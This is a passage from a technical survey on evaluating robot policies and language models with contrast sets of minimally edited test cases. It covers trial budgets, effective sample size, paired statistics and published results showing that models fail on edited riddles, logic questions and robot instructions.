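The physical experiment used the wheeled robot in the mock studio flat, with five scenes that volunteers had designed. The policy had learned mostly in simulation, and its few real training examples all came from one furniture arrangement that was not in the test. Each scene had one edit of each of the four kinds, giving 20 edited cases alongside the five originals. The robot attempted each case three times, for 75 trials. Each trial scored 50% if the robot reached only the first of the two places in the instruction and 100% if it reached both.

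Setting up a new scene meant moving furniture 8.8 metres on average, while four edits of one scene took about 1 metre. Anwar and colleagues report that 20 more trials across the five scenes came at "the additional cost of 1 meter", which could mean 1 metre per scene or 1 metre altogether. Five scenes and their edits would therefore require moving furniture 49 metres on the first reading or 45 on the second, and either is far less than the 220 metres needed for 25 new scenes.

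In the appendix, they report a gain of nearly three times as many trials when furniture can be moved a total of 35 metres. The averages above would predict between four and five times as many, so three is the safer figure for planning. They also measured effort in seconds and found much the same pattern, since the time needed to move furniture grew almost in proportion to the distance.

The robot's average progress on the contrast set was close to its average on the originals. It did better on edits that changed the correct route than on rewordings and irrelevant changes to the scene. A policy that ignored its instructions would show the opposite pattern, at least on the instruction edits, so this one seems to have used the instructions but depended too much on their wording.

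The most striking example is an instruction to go past a lamp and some plants and stop at a bookshelf. The robot averaged 100% over three runs with the original wording and 33% over three with a rewording. The 33% could come from one perfect run and two that reached neither place, or from two that reached only the first place and one that reached neither. If the wording made no difference, randomly splitting the six results into two groups of three would favour the original this much one time in five in the first case and one time in twenty in the second. Anwar and colleagues report that the trend continued with other rewordings, which is better evidence than this one example.

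### Running a contrast set on a fixed budget

Their procedure for keeping within a budget is short:

1. Choose a budget K, such as 35 metres, and list the edits.
2. Take the first case in the test set and apply the first edit.
3. Arrange the scene, starting from the state in which the last trial left it, and record how far the objects move.
4. Run the policy and add the distance to the total.
5. Stop if the total exceeds K. Otherwise apply the next edit, or move on to the next case if there are no edits left.

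The money will usually run out partway through a contrast set. Calculating consistency requires complete sets, so it is better to check before starting each one that the remaining budget covers all of it. Shuffling the original cases first also helps, because the money may run out before the evaluator reaches the end of the list.

A contrast set also covers fewer originals than ordinary evaluation with the same number of trials. If each original in the block-pushing experiment ran with all four of its edits, the 380 trials covered only 76 originals, and trials that could have covered the other 174 were used for edits.

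Step 3 saves work by leaving out the reset between edits, but this can spoil the comparison. Suppose the arm has just pushed a red block to the right-hand edge of the table, and the edited instruction is to push it left. The block now has much further to go than from its original position. The two cases differ in the starting scene as well as in one word of the instruction, so they are no longer a minimal pair.

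The starting scene also depends on what the policy did in earlier cases. If one policy pushes the block to the edge and another fails and leaves it in the middle, they start the next case from different scenes. If the second policy then does better, an evaluator can't tell whether it did so because it understood the instruction or because its case was easier.

The navigation experiment mostly avoids this problem because the robot is not supposed to move the furniture, so returning the robot to its starting point restores the scene. In a tabletop experiment, someone has to put back the objects the arm moved, often only one or two. This is worth doing whenever the evaluator wants to compare an original with its edit, and it should be counted as part of the work of resetting the scene.

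### Why 75 trials may be worth only 14

Trials in the same scene share the furniture, the lighting and the places where the robot can get stuck. If the policy fails because of the scene, it will probably fail on most edits of that scene too. Fifteen failures in one room are therefore much weaker evidence of a general fault than one failure in each of fifteen rooms.

Statisticians account for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the average equally precisely:

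effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials and m is the number per scene. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenes. It is 0 if the scene makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a scene gives the same result.

The navigation experiment had 15 trials in each of five scenes. Five scenes are too few to estimate ρ well, so suppose it is 0.3. The effective sample size is then

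75 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.3) = 75 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 14.

The table shows how much this depends on ρ and on the number of scenes.

| Assumed ρ | 75 trials in 5 scenes | 25 trials in 5 scenes | 75 trials in 25 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 18 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 11 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 38 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

With a ρ of 0.3, running each of the 25 cases once gives as much information as 11 independent trials, and the other 50 trials add the equivalent of only three more. They may add even less, because the formula treats three runs of one case like runs of three different edits, and repeated runs are probably more alike. However many trials are run in five scenes, they can't give more information than 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 17, independent trials, and only new scenes can raise that limit.

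The same formula applies to text. Twenty edited questions about one paragraph provide less information than twenty questions about different paragraphs, because a model that misreads the one paragraph may get most of the edited questions wrong.

### Choosing the number of edits

If the aim is to estimate an average, the best number of trials per scene depends on the cost of a new scene compared with the cost of another trial in the same one. Let F be the cost of preparing a scene and E the cost of each trial in it. For a fixed budget, the estimate is most precise when

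m = √[(F ÷ E) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ].

In the flat, F is about 8.8 metres and E is about 0.25 metres. With a ρ of 0.3, m is about 9, or the original and eight edits. But measuring in metres leaves out the time it takes to run the robot. If preparing a room took 30 minutes, and making an edit and running the trial took 5, m would be about 4, or the original and three edits.

The result is very different for the block-pushing experiment. If its 380 trials came in sets of five, each edit took about 0.64 metres of effort, more than half that of a new scene. With a ρ of 0.3, those trials are equivalent to 380 ÷ 2.2, or about 173 independent ones. Ordinary evaluation provided 250 for the same effort. The contrast set would give a more precise average only if ρ were below 0.13, so it may not have saved any work in estimating the average.

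In the flat, 49 metres would be enough for five or six new scenes, or for five scenes with all their edits. With one run per case, the five scenes with edits are equivalent to about 11 independent trials, roughly twice as many as the new scenes provide. Editing is therefore a good way to save work when a new scene takes many times as much work as an edit, as it does with furniture.

These calculations assume that edited cases have the same average score as originals. If the averages differ, extra edits reduce the estimate's random error but not its bias.

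### Comparing each edit with its own original

The correlation that makes an average less precise makes a comparison more precise. If a room is difficult, it tends to lower the score on both the original and its edit, and most of that effect disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(2σ² ÷ n) × (1 − r),

where σ² is the variance of a single result, assumed equal for both versions, and r is the correlation between the original and its edit. If r is 0.3, 70 pairs are as informative as 100 originals and 100 edits from unrelated scenes.

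For right-or-wrong answers, the evaluator can work this out from the pairs in which only one version is right. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the original is right, and c the number in which only the edit is right. The standard error of the drop, a measure of how far it is likely to be off by chance, is

√[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n.

Pairing reduces the standard error only if the model tends to get both versions of a case right or both wrong. In the earlier example, a model gets 90 of 100 originals and 70 of 100 edits right. If it also gets the edits of the 10 missed originals wrong, b is 20, c is 0 and the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. If the originals and edits were unrelated cases, the same scores would give a standard error of 5.5 points, and reducing it to 4.0 would take nearly twice as many cases. But if the model gets the edits of all 10 missed originals right,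 b is 30, c is 10 and the standard error rises to 6.0 points.

The number of scenes still limits how far the evaluator can generalise, because an edit may do more harm in some scenes than in others. The right way to test rewordings in the flat is to average the three runs of each version in each scene and subtract one average from the other, which leaves one difference per scene. If rewording had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, the scores in all five scenes would fall one time in 32. Even a fault that appears in all five scenes is therefore only just distinguishable from chance.

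Making one edit of each important type in many scenes is a better way to find faults than making many similar edits in a few. The abilities being tested determine how many edits each scene needs, and the smallest drop in performance worth detecting determines how many scenes are needed.

### Matching the benchmark score or exposing what it hides

Anwar and colleagues wanted their contrast sets both to estimate the benchmark score cheaply and to reveal a policy's weaknesses. These aims conflict. Let μ be the benchmark score and bₖ the amount by which edits of type k raise or lower it. If all types are equally common, the average score on the edits is

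μ + average of all bₖ.

This is a good estimate of μ only if the bₖ are all small or cancel out. But an edit that exposes a serious fault has a large negative bₖ, so the more faults the edits expose, the further the average falls below the benchmark score, unless other edits make the task easier.

In the block-pushing experiment, the mix of edits came closest to the benchmark score because the low scores on instruction edits and the high scores on scene edits partly cancelled out. That may not happen with another policy. Suppose a policy scores 60 on the benchmark, 50 on instruction edits and 70 on scene edits. The edits average 60, which matches the benchmark score. If its developers then fix its trouble with direction words and it scores 60 on the instruction edits, the edits average 65, which is a worse estimate of its benchmark score even though the policy has improved.

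A contrast set also cannot estimate the benchmark score better than the full benchmark does. The target was the average on the particular cases in the test set, so running all of them gives the exact answer. A contrast set is only useful for this purpose if the evaluator cannot run them all.

Gardner and colleagues had the opposite aim. They were looking for a gap between the benchmark score and the scores on their edited cases, even though that gap would make the lower scores poor estimates of the benchmark score. If a model's average is the same on the contrast set and the benchmark, the model may have no weaknesses that the edits can detect, or its strengths and weaknesses may have cancelled out.

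An evaluator with both aims should report the two results separately, because averaging all the cases together obscures both. If the originals are a random sample of the test set, scores on them alone give an unbiased estimate of the benchmark score. The paired drop for each type of edit shows weaknesses that the benchmark score does not reveal.

### Other ways to save robot trials

Evaluators can also let a statistical model choose the next trial. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, train a small network to predict how well each policy will do on each task, based on the results so far. It then picks the experiment with the highest value of

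expected information ÷ (λ × switching cost + 1),

where the switching cost is the work of changing to another task and λ determines how much that work counts. They tested this on existing results, including one set with 81 tasks and five policies. It estimated average scores at lower cost than random selection, but was only slightly better at predicting the full range of outcomes. They note that finding a policy's worst tasks would need a different rule for choosing trials.

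Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a similar idea with a single policy. They ran 2,331 physical trials across three tasks, covering every feasible combination of object position, table height and camera position, and compared ways of choosing 100 of those trials to predict the rest. Active selection typically matched random selection's best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

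Both methods predict untested cases from similar cases the robot has already attempted. This is risky for answer-changing edits, which are useful because a policy may handle two very similar cases differently. "Push the block right" and "push the block left" differ by only one word, so a statistical model could easily predict that a policy that follows one instruction will follow the other.

Another option is to stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but checking an ordinary significance test after every trial produces too many false alarms. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) introduce a test called STEP that allows repeated checks. It can compare two policies, or one policy under two conditions, such as original and edited cases. In one experiment, a robot that cleaned up spills succeeded in 80% of trials with a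 familiar towel and mug and 28% with unfamiliar ones. STEP detected the difference using 8 to 13 of the 50 available trials per condition, depending on the settings.

Small differences take many more trials to confirm. When the researchers made distracting objects more common in a toy kitchen, the success rate fell from 68% to 59%, but the test was still inconclusive after 100 trials per condition. They estimate that confirming a difference of this size would require planning for about 500 trials.

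Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend early stopping to partial credit. Compared with a fixed number of trials, their method, N-SCORE, saved about 70% of trials in simulation and 45% on physical robots. It multiplies the evidence after each comparison by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the two scores, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier results. The evidence starts at 1, and the evaluator can stop when it reaches 20, which limits false alarms to 5%.

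STEP and N-SCORE assume independent trials, so an evaluator who treats 15 trials from one room as independent may stop too early. With N-SCORE, the evaluator can instead enter one pair of averages per scene, r₁ for the original and r₀ for its edits. Each scene can then at most double the evidence, and the first adds nothing because ξ starts at 0. Even for a policy that passes every original and fails every edit, the test would need at least six scenes, one more than the navigation experiment had.

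Faster resets may remove much of the reason to avoid resetting. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports 180 physical trials on 18 tasks in 202 minutes, or just over a minute per trial including the reset. At that speed, an evaluator has time to restore a tabletop scene before every edit.

Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEvals*, eliminate manual resets. One model writes a new task for the scene left by the last trial, and another grades the video. This raised the number of trials per hour from 14.8 to 23.0 and cut active human work from 4 hours to 5 minutes per 100 trials. The ranking of five policies matched a manual evaluation, except that the bottom two swapped places. Success rates were much lower, with the best policy succeeding in 13.1% of these trials and 31.6% of the manual ones, though the tasks also differed. Because each policy changes its own future scenes, Sandhu and colleagues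 recommend the method for screening policies before controlled tests, which include contrast sets.

Restoring a scene in simulation takes no physical work. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) ran 120 simulated tasks with different wordings of each instruction. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 28.0% with the default instructions to 15.3% with vague ones. The simulator ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark on physical robots, but a random ranking would match one time in 24. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a trained model as the simulator, offers stronger evidence of agreement with RoboArena. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the whole evaluation took about 100 hours of graphics processor time.

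Simulated scores can still be wrong in absolute terms. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a strong correlation with physical results but slightly higher scores in simulation. If the simulator raises scores on originals and edits equally, the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Some errors would remain, for example if the simulator makes two similar objects easier to tell apart, which helps mainly on edits that test the difference between them. A simulator could have this problem and still rank policies correctly, so the evaluator would have to run some of the same pairs on a physical robot and check whether scores drop by the same amount from original to edit.

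*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses such matched trials to correct simulation results. It runs a small number of cases both in simulation and on the robot, measures the simulator's error on them, and uses that error to correct the average from a much larger number of simulated trials. This reduced the number of physical trials needed for an equally precise estimate by 20 to 25%. An evaluator could apply the same correction to the drop in performance from original to edited cases, starting both physical trials in each pair from the same restored scene.

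## What contrast sets have shown about language models

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues tested models trained on each benchmark's own training data, and all of them did worse on the edited cases. Developers rarely train today's language models for a single benchmark, but the models' training data covers much of the web, including many test questions and their answers.

Most later studies of small edits use the term "robustness" for what they measure. Many of them make only edits that leave the correct answer unchanged, so they can't show whether a model would respond differently to a changed request.

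### Edits that keep the correct answer

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks and irrelevant personas to the questions of eight benchmarks, and had a model paraphrase the questions. None of these edits changes the correct answer. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful typing or spacing edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical edit because they use the worst edit of each kind, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

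Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. They ran each test only once and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the edits from random variation between runs. Models with nearly equal scores also swap places easily, so the changes in ranking may not be a serious problem for leaderboards.

A change in average accuracy can also understate what an edit does. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and an edit makes it fail 10 that it used to get right and get right 10 that it used to fail. Its accuracy stays the same, but its result changes on 20 questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found this pattern on a smaller scale in *The Illusion of Robustness* when they put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless, made-up words in front of benchmark questions, which is also an answer-preserving edit.

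They asked each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without it. Let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers to question i with the nonsense, minus the share without it. Averaging Δᵢ over all N questions gives the usual change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Their measure of instability ignores the sign, so nothing cancels:

instability = (1/N) × Σ |Δᵢ|

This number would be positive by chance even if the nonsense had no effect. The researchers therefore resampled the answers given without nonsense, calculated how much instability chance alone would produce, and subtracted it.

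On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost only 2.1 points of accuracy, but its instability was 4.6 points and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by an average of 26.2 points. GPT-5.5 gained 0.3 points, with an instability of 2.4 points and an average loss of 10.0 points on the worst-affected tenth. A little reasoning closed most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

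The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro was zero. A few badly written questions are therefore unlikely to be the cause, since they would probably have affected several models at once.

### IFEval++

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of edit in IFEval++, an extension of IFEval. Each of its 541 sets contains an original prompt, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, and nine related prompts. A language model wrote the related prompts in three ways.

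| Edit (three per set) | Edited prompt | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Asks for a "blog-style article" of at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
| Added distractor | Also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Reconfiguration | Asks for around 450 words | Around 450 words |

A model can ignore every distractor and still pass, because the program checks only the original requirement. Only the reconfigured prompts can test whether a model notices a change, and some of them don't. Some requirements, such as answering in JSON (a data format), have no number to alter. For these, the edit changes the task but not the check, so a model that answered the old task in JSON would still pass.

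Dong and colleagues checked for faulty edits by giving GPT-5-mini each new prompt and the code that would grade it. They tested this checker on 3,000 prompts with planted errors and it missed three, though planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones. The checker also flagged some of IFEval's own prompts, and the researchers corrected the many that turned out to be faulty or ambiguous.

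They then tested 46 models. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but got all ten prompts right in 78.4% of the sets, a relative drop of 18.3%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Much of this drop comes from the size of the sets. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of following each prompt, and its failures were unrelated, it would get all ten right in only 66% of the sets (0.959¹⁰). It scored higher than that, so the 18.3% drop does not show that GPT-5 follows the edited prompts less reliably than the originals. The results for each kind of edit are more informative. GPT-5 got the original and all three rephrasings right in 90.4% of the sets, the original and all three reconfigurations in 88.7%, and the original and all three distractors in 86.5%. It therefore handled changed requirements almost as well as changed wording.

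Among the 26 open models, Gemma-3-27B rose from 17th on the original prompts to 7th on complete sets. Its exact rank means little, because only 2.2 points, or about 12 sets, separate second place from eighth. Still, the second-place model's lead over Gemma shrank from 6.3 points on the original prompts to 1.8 on complete sets.

In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model Qwen3-8B fail many cases that it had passed, even though any response that met the old limit would also meet the new one. The model writes a new response to each prompt, and a tiny change in the prompt can lead to a different text. If the first response has 590 words and the second has 620, the model passes with the limit of 600 and fails with the limit of 610.

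The models seem to have read the length instruction but had trouble keeping to it. Another experiment in the same study supports this. Models wrote several responses to each prompt, and the prompt counted as passed if any response met the requirements. With three attempts per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B scored higher than the best open model did with one. The models could often produce a correct response, but not every time.

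### Edits that make the old answer wrong

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They had Claude Sonnet 4 swap a key word in each problem, such as "max" for "min", so that the old solution should no longer be correct. They repeated this up to ten times per problem, keeping the earlier swaps each time. Six models from 2025 wrote programs for the edited problems: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking.

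The researchers ran every program on the tests for the original problem. If a program passed, the model had solved the original problem. They counted the model as having adapted when its program failed, which happened in 54% of cases.

That figure could be too high, because a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem. The models failed roughly 8 to 15% of the problems even before any edit, so some of the 54% must be ordinary mistakes. The figure could also be too low, because a swapped word may not always change which program is correct, and when it doesn't, a program that passes the old tests is still right. Running the programs on new tests written for the edited problems would settle both questions.

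The prompts also kept the original function names, which could contradict the edit. For example, the text might ask for a minimum while the function was still called something like "maxProfit", which might make a human programmer hesitate too. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the names with the neutral word "solved", the share of adapted programs rose to 66%. Models with extended reasoning did not adapt significantly more or less often than the others.

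*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test by changing a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

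Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. In 90.8% of the errors on the edited versions, the model answered as if the question contained a trick. The edited questions still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick. But 100 human participants given the same wording scored 80.5% on the edited versions and 50.5% on the riddles, so the edits did not make the questions harder for people. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, and the drop might be smaller with it.

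*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar error on the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle in which a game-show contestant should switch to another door. After an edit reversed the correct answer, several models still recommended switching.

### New numbers and logical reformulations

Changing a number in a word problem changes the answer but usually not the reasoning needed to reach it. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, then asked, "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model and type of prompt.

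GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. With 60 attempts per version, the gap is too large to be due to chance. It isn't visible in GPT-4's average of 48%.

To find out whether some of the numbers were harder than others, the researchers asked different questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original problem did well on these questions, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could evidently handle the arithmetic and the family relations separately, but did not combine them reliably.

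Models trained to reason step by step scored higher on average, though many models' scores still varied widely between versions. On a variant about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8%, compared with 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends variant. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little, but Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that the training data for these two models included similar problems.

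Most logical reformulations of a question keep its answer but make it harder to work out. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) presents CRTBench, which is built from 350 short logic questions with four reformulations each. One question gives the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version gives the rule as "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The answer to all three versions is yes. Of the four reformulations, only the reversed question, "Is the ground not wet?", changes the answer to no.

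The table shows the share of original questions each model answered correctly, its consistency across all five versions, and the share of pairs in which it answered both the original and one reformulation correctly.

| Model | Original | All five | Contrapositive | Double negation | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
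| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini did better on the edit that changes the answer than on the two difficult edits that keep it the same. It usually handled the added "not" correctly and failed mostly on more complicated logic. People also find stacked negatives confusing, and Gu and Chen give no human scores for comparison, so harder questions may account for a good part of the drop.

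Reasoning helped the smaller model a great deal but did not change GPT-5.4's overall consistency. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on sets with nested negatives but fell from 92% to 20% on sets about "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" sets, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and each of those answers was wrong according to the answer key.

Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution, but some of the questions may be flawed. In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" does not imply that some unicorn is white, because there may be no unicorns. If the questions depend on inferences like this one, a careful reasoner could defend "Cannot be determined". A logician could easily check this by answering the 50 original questions in this group without the key.

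### Memorised and faulty items

The riddle experiment has the most direct evidence of memorisation. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, depending on the model. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. This pattern would not appear if the edited riddles were simply harder or faulty.

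Nezhurina and colleagues deliberately produced memorisation by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice problem. Before this training, the model failed nearly every version of the problem. Afterwards, it got most versions right almost every time, but still did badly on a closely related problem about both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the Alice problem appeared online, showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect its training data included the problem, but they could not check.

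The programming problems are probably familiar to the models as well. Ismailov and Asanova deleted more and more words from each problem, and as long as the function name remained, the models still passed the original tests in about 85% of cases. The name and the starting code also give clues, so recall may not fully explain the result.

Rewording is a poor way to detect memorisation, because a memorised answer is still correct afterwards. *Reveree* (2026) tested AI agents on security puzzles, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Models could recall flags from the picoCTF collection when given only the puzzle descriptions. Even so, renaming and paraphrasing the puzzles changed the success rate on picoCTF by at most five points.

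Faulty edits can make models look worse than they are. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in three benchmarks and tested 23 models. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by 7.7 points with the synonyms, and by 1.6 points when they rearranged the sentences but kept the words. They conclude that models depend heavily on particular words.

One of the paper's own examples suggests another cause. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The edit changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory well might hesitate over that option, since nobody calls it that. The model that made the edits had instructions to keep technical terms but did not always follow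 them. The 7.7 points therefore reflect both sensitivity to wording and damage to the questions. To separate the two, people who know the subjects would have to check the edited questions.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Most of the models above are older than the current generation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models released since late July 2026 on simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Each of its 136 sets has an original task and three variants. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture, and the correct answer sometimes changes.

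Each model attempted every task six times. The researchers used these attempts to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of the four tasks in a set four times. The table compares earlier and later versions of three models.

| Model | Correct on one attempt | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
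| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |

Models have therefore quickly become more reliable on simple tasks, even between versions released a few months apart. The scores would be higher on ordinary simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that an earlier model had failed at least once.

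All three newer versions improved more on vision than on calculation and simple rules, where they had less room to improve. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the all-correct score rose from 30.5% to 62.4% on vision and from 70.8% to 83.3% on calculation and rules. Vision is still harder, and misread images caused about 73% of all wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 90.2% on vision and 98.3% on calculation and rules. Reasoning helps much more with calculation and rules than with vision. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its all-correct score from 97.5% to 55.1% on calculation and rules, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Evaluators should therefore test a model at the reasoning setting its users will have.

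These models still sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one asked. This accounts for about 8% of their wrong answers, or less than 1% of all attempts. But few of the tasks are altered versions of famous puzzles, so the rate on edited riddles could be much higher. Running the 30 riddle pairs on these models with reasoning switched on would be a better test.

Random variation explains a large part of the remaining failures. On average, about half of the shortfall in the all-correct score came from tasks that a model failed on every attempt, and the other half from tasks that it sometimes got right. Among the top 12 models, most sets with any failure had only one failed task out of four.

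Different models often failed the same task. In one spatial reasoning set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three tasks together had 11 wrong answers. Reviewers had found nothing wrong with the variant, but the human volunteers had solved only the original tasks, so nobody had measured whether people also find the variant harder.

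## What contrast sets have shown about robot policies

Robot policies perform far worse than current language models on edits that change the correct answer. In many of their failures, the arm carries out the task it learned for the scene, often competently, and the new instruction has little effect.

### A new instruction in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues tested this directly with LIBERO-CF, their set of 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes. In fifteen tasks, the target is an object that was only part of the background in training. Ten tasks have a different target from the usual one, and ten require a sequence of steps with new targets. In the other fifteen, the target is an object that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. The three policies in the table used the weights their developers had released for LIBERO, so all three had been trained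 in these scenes.

| Result | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task, with its instruction: completes it | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Standard task, no instruction: completes it | 69.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| New task: touches the requested object | 4.7% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| New task: completes it | 0.4% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| New task: completes the old task | 78.6% | 45.0% | 60.9% |

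π0.5 completes about half of the standard tasks with no instruction at all. When the instruction asks for a new task, it completes that task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. A fourth policy, X-VLA, completed the new task in 13.8% of trials and the old one in 39.3%.

A test with empty instructions can make a policy look more responsive to language than it is. By that test, π0 depends on language the most, failing four times out of five. Yet when the instruction asks for something else, it still completes the old task in 45.0% of trials. It seems to need a sentence of the usual kind to act properly, but the meaning of the sentence has much less effect.

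*Encoded but Not in Control* supports this reading with two nonsense edits. On the original tasks of LIBERO's Object suite, replacing the object names with random nouns lowered π0.5's success rate only from 98.2% to 96.6%, while an unrelated sentence lowered it to 64.9%. On the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, random nouns lowered the success rate from 98.0% to 81.5%, and an unrelated sentence lowered it to 11.7%.

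The same study also tested instructions that named each of the other objects in the Object scenes. π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0% of trials and for the original one in 86.5%. Three other policies each went for the original object in at least 96% of trials. Two of these, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world action models, which learn to predict how the video of a scene will continue as well as how the robot should move. Learning to predict video evidently did not solve the problem. The problem also occurred in six physical scenes, where π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, did so in 94.2%.

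### Taking the old object away

A policy could fail at a new task because it lacks the skill, does not connect the word with the object, or is drawn away by something else in the scene. For the 15 tasks about background objects, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene, as described earlier. This edit separates the last possibility from the other two.

| Policy | Touches the requested object | Completes the new task |
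|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

Success doubled when the old task's object was removed, so in many of the failed trials the arm could have done the new task but went to the old object instead. Removing that object would not have helped if the policies had lacked the skill or the vocabulary. Some of the gain may be due to chance, because an arm that grasps at any object will hit the right one more often when there are fewer of them. Removing an object that neither task uses would show how much of the gain this explains.

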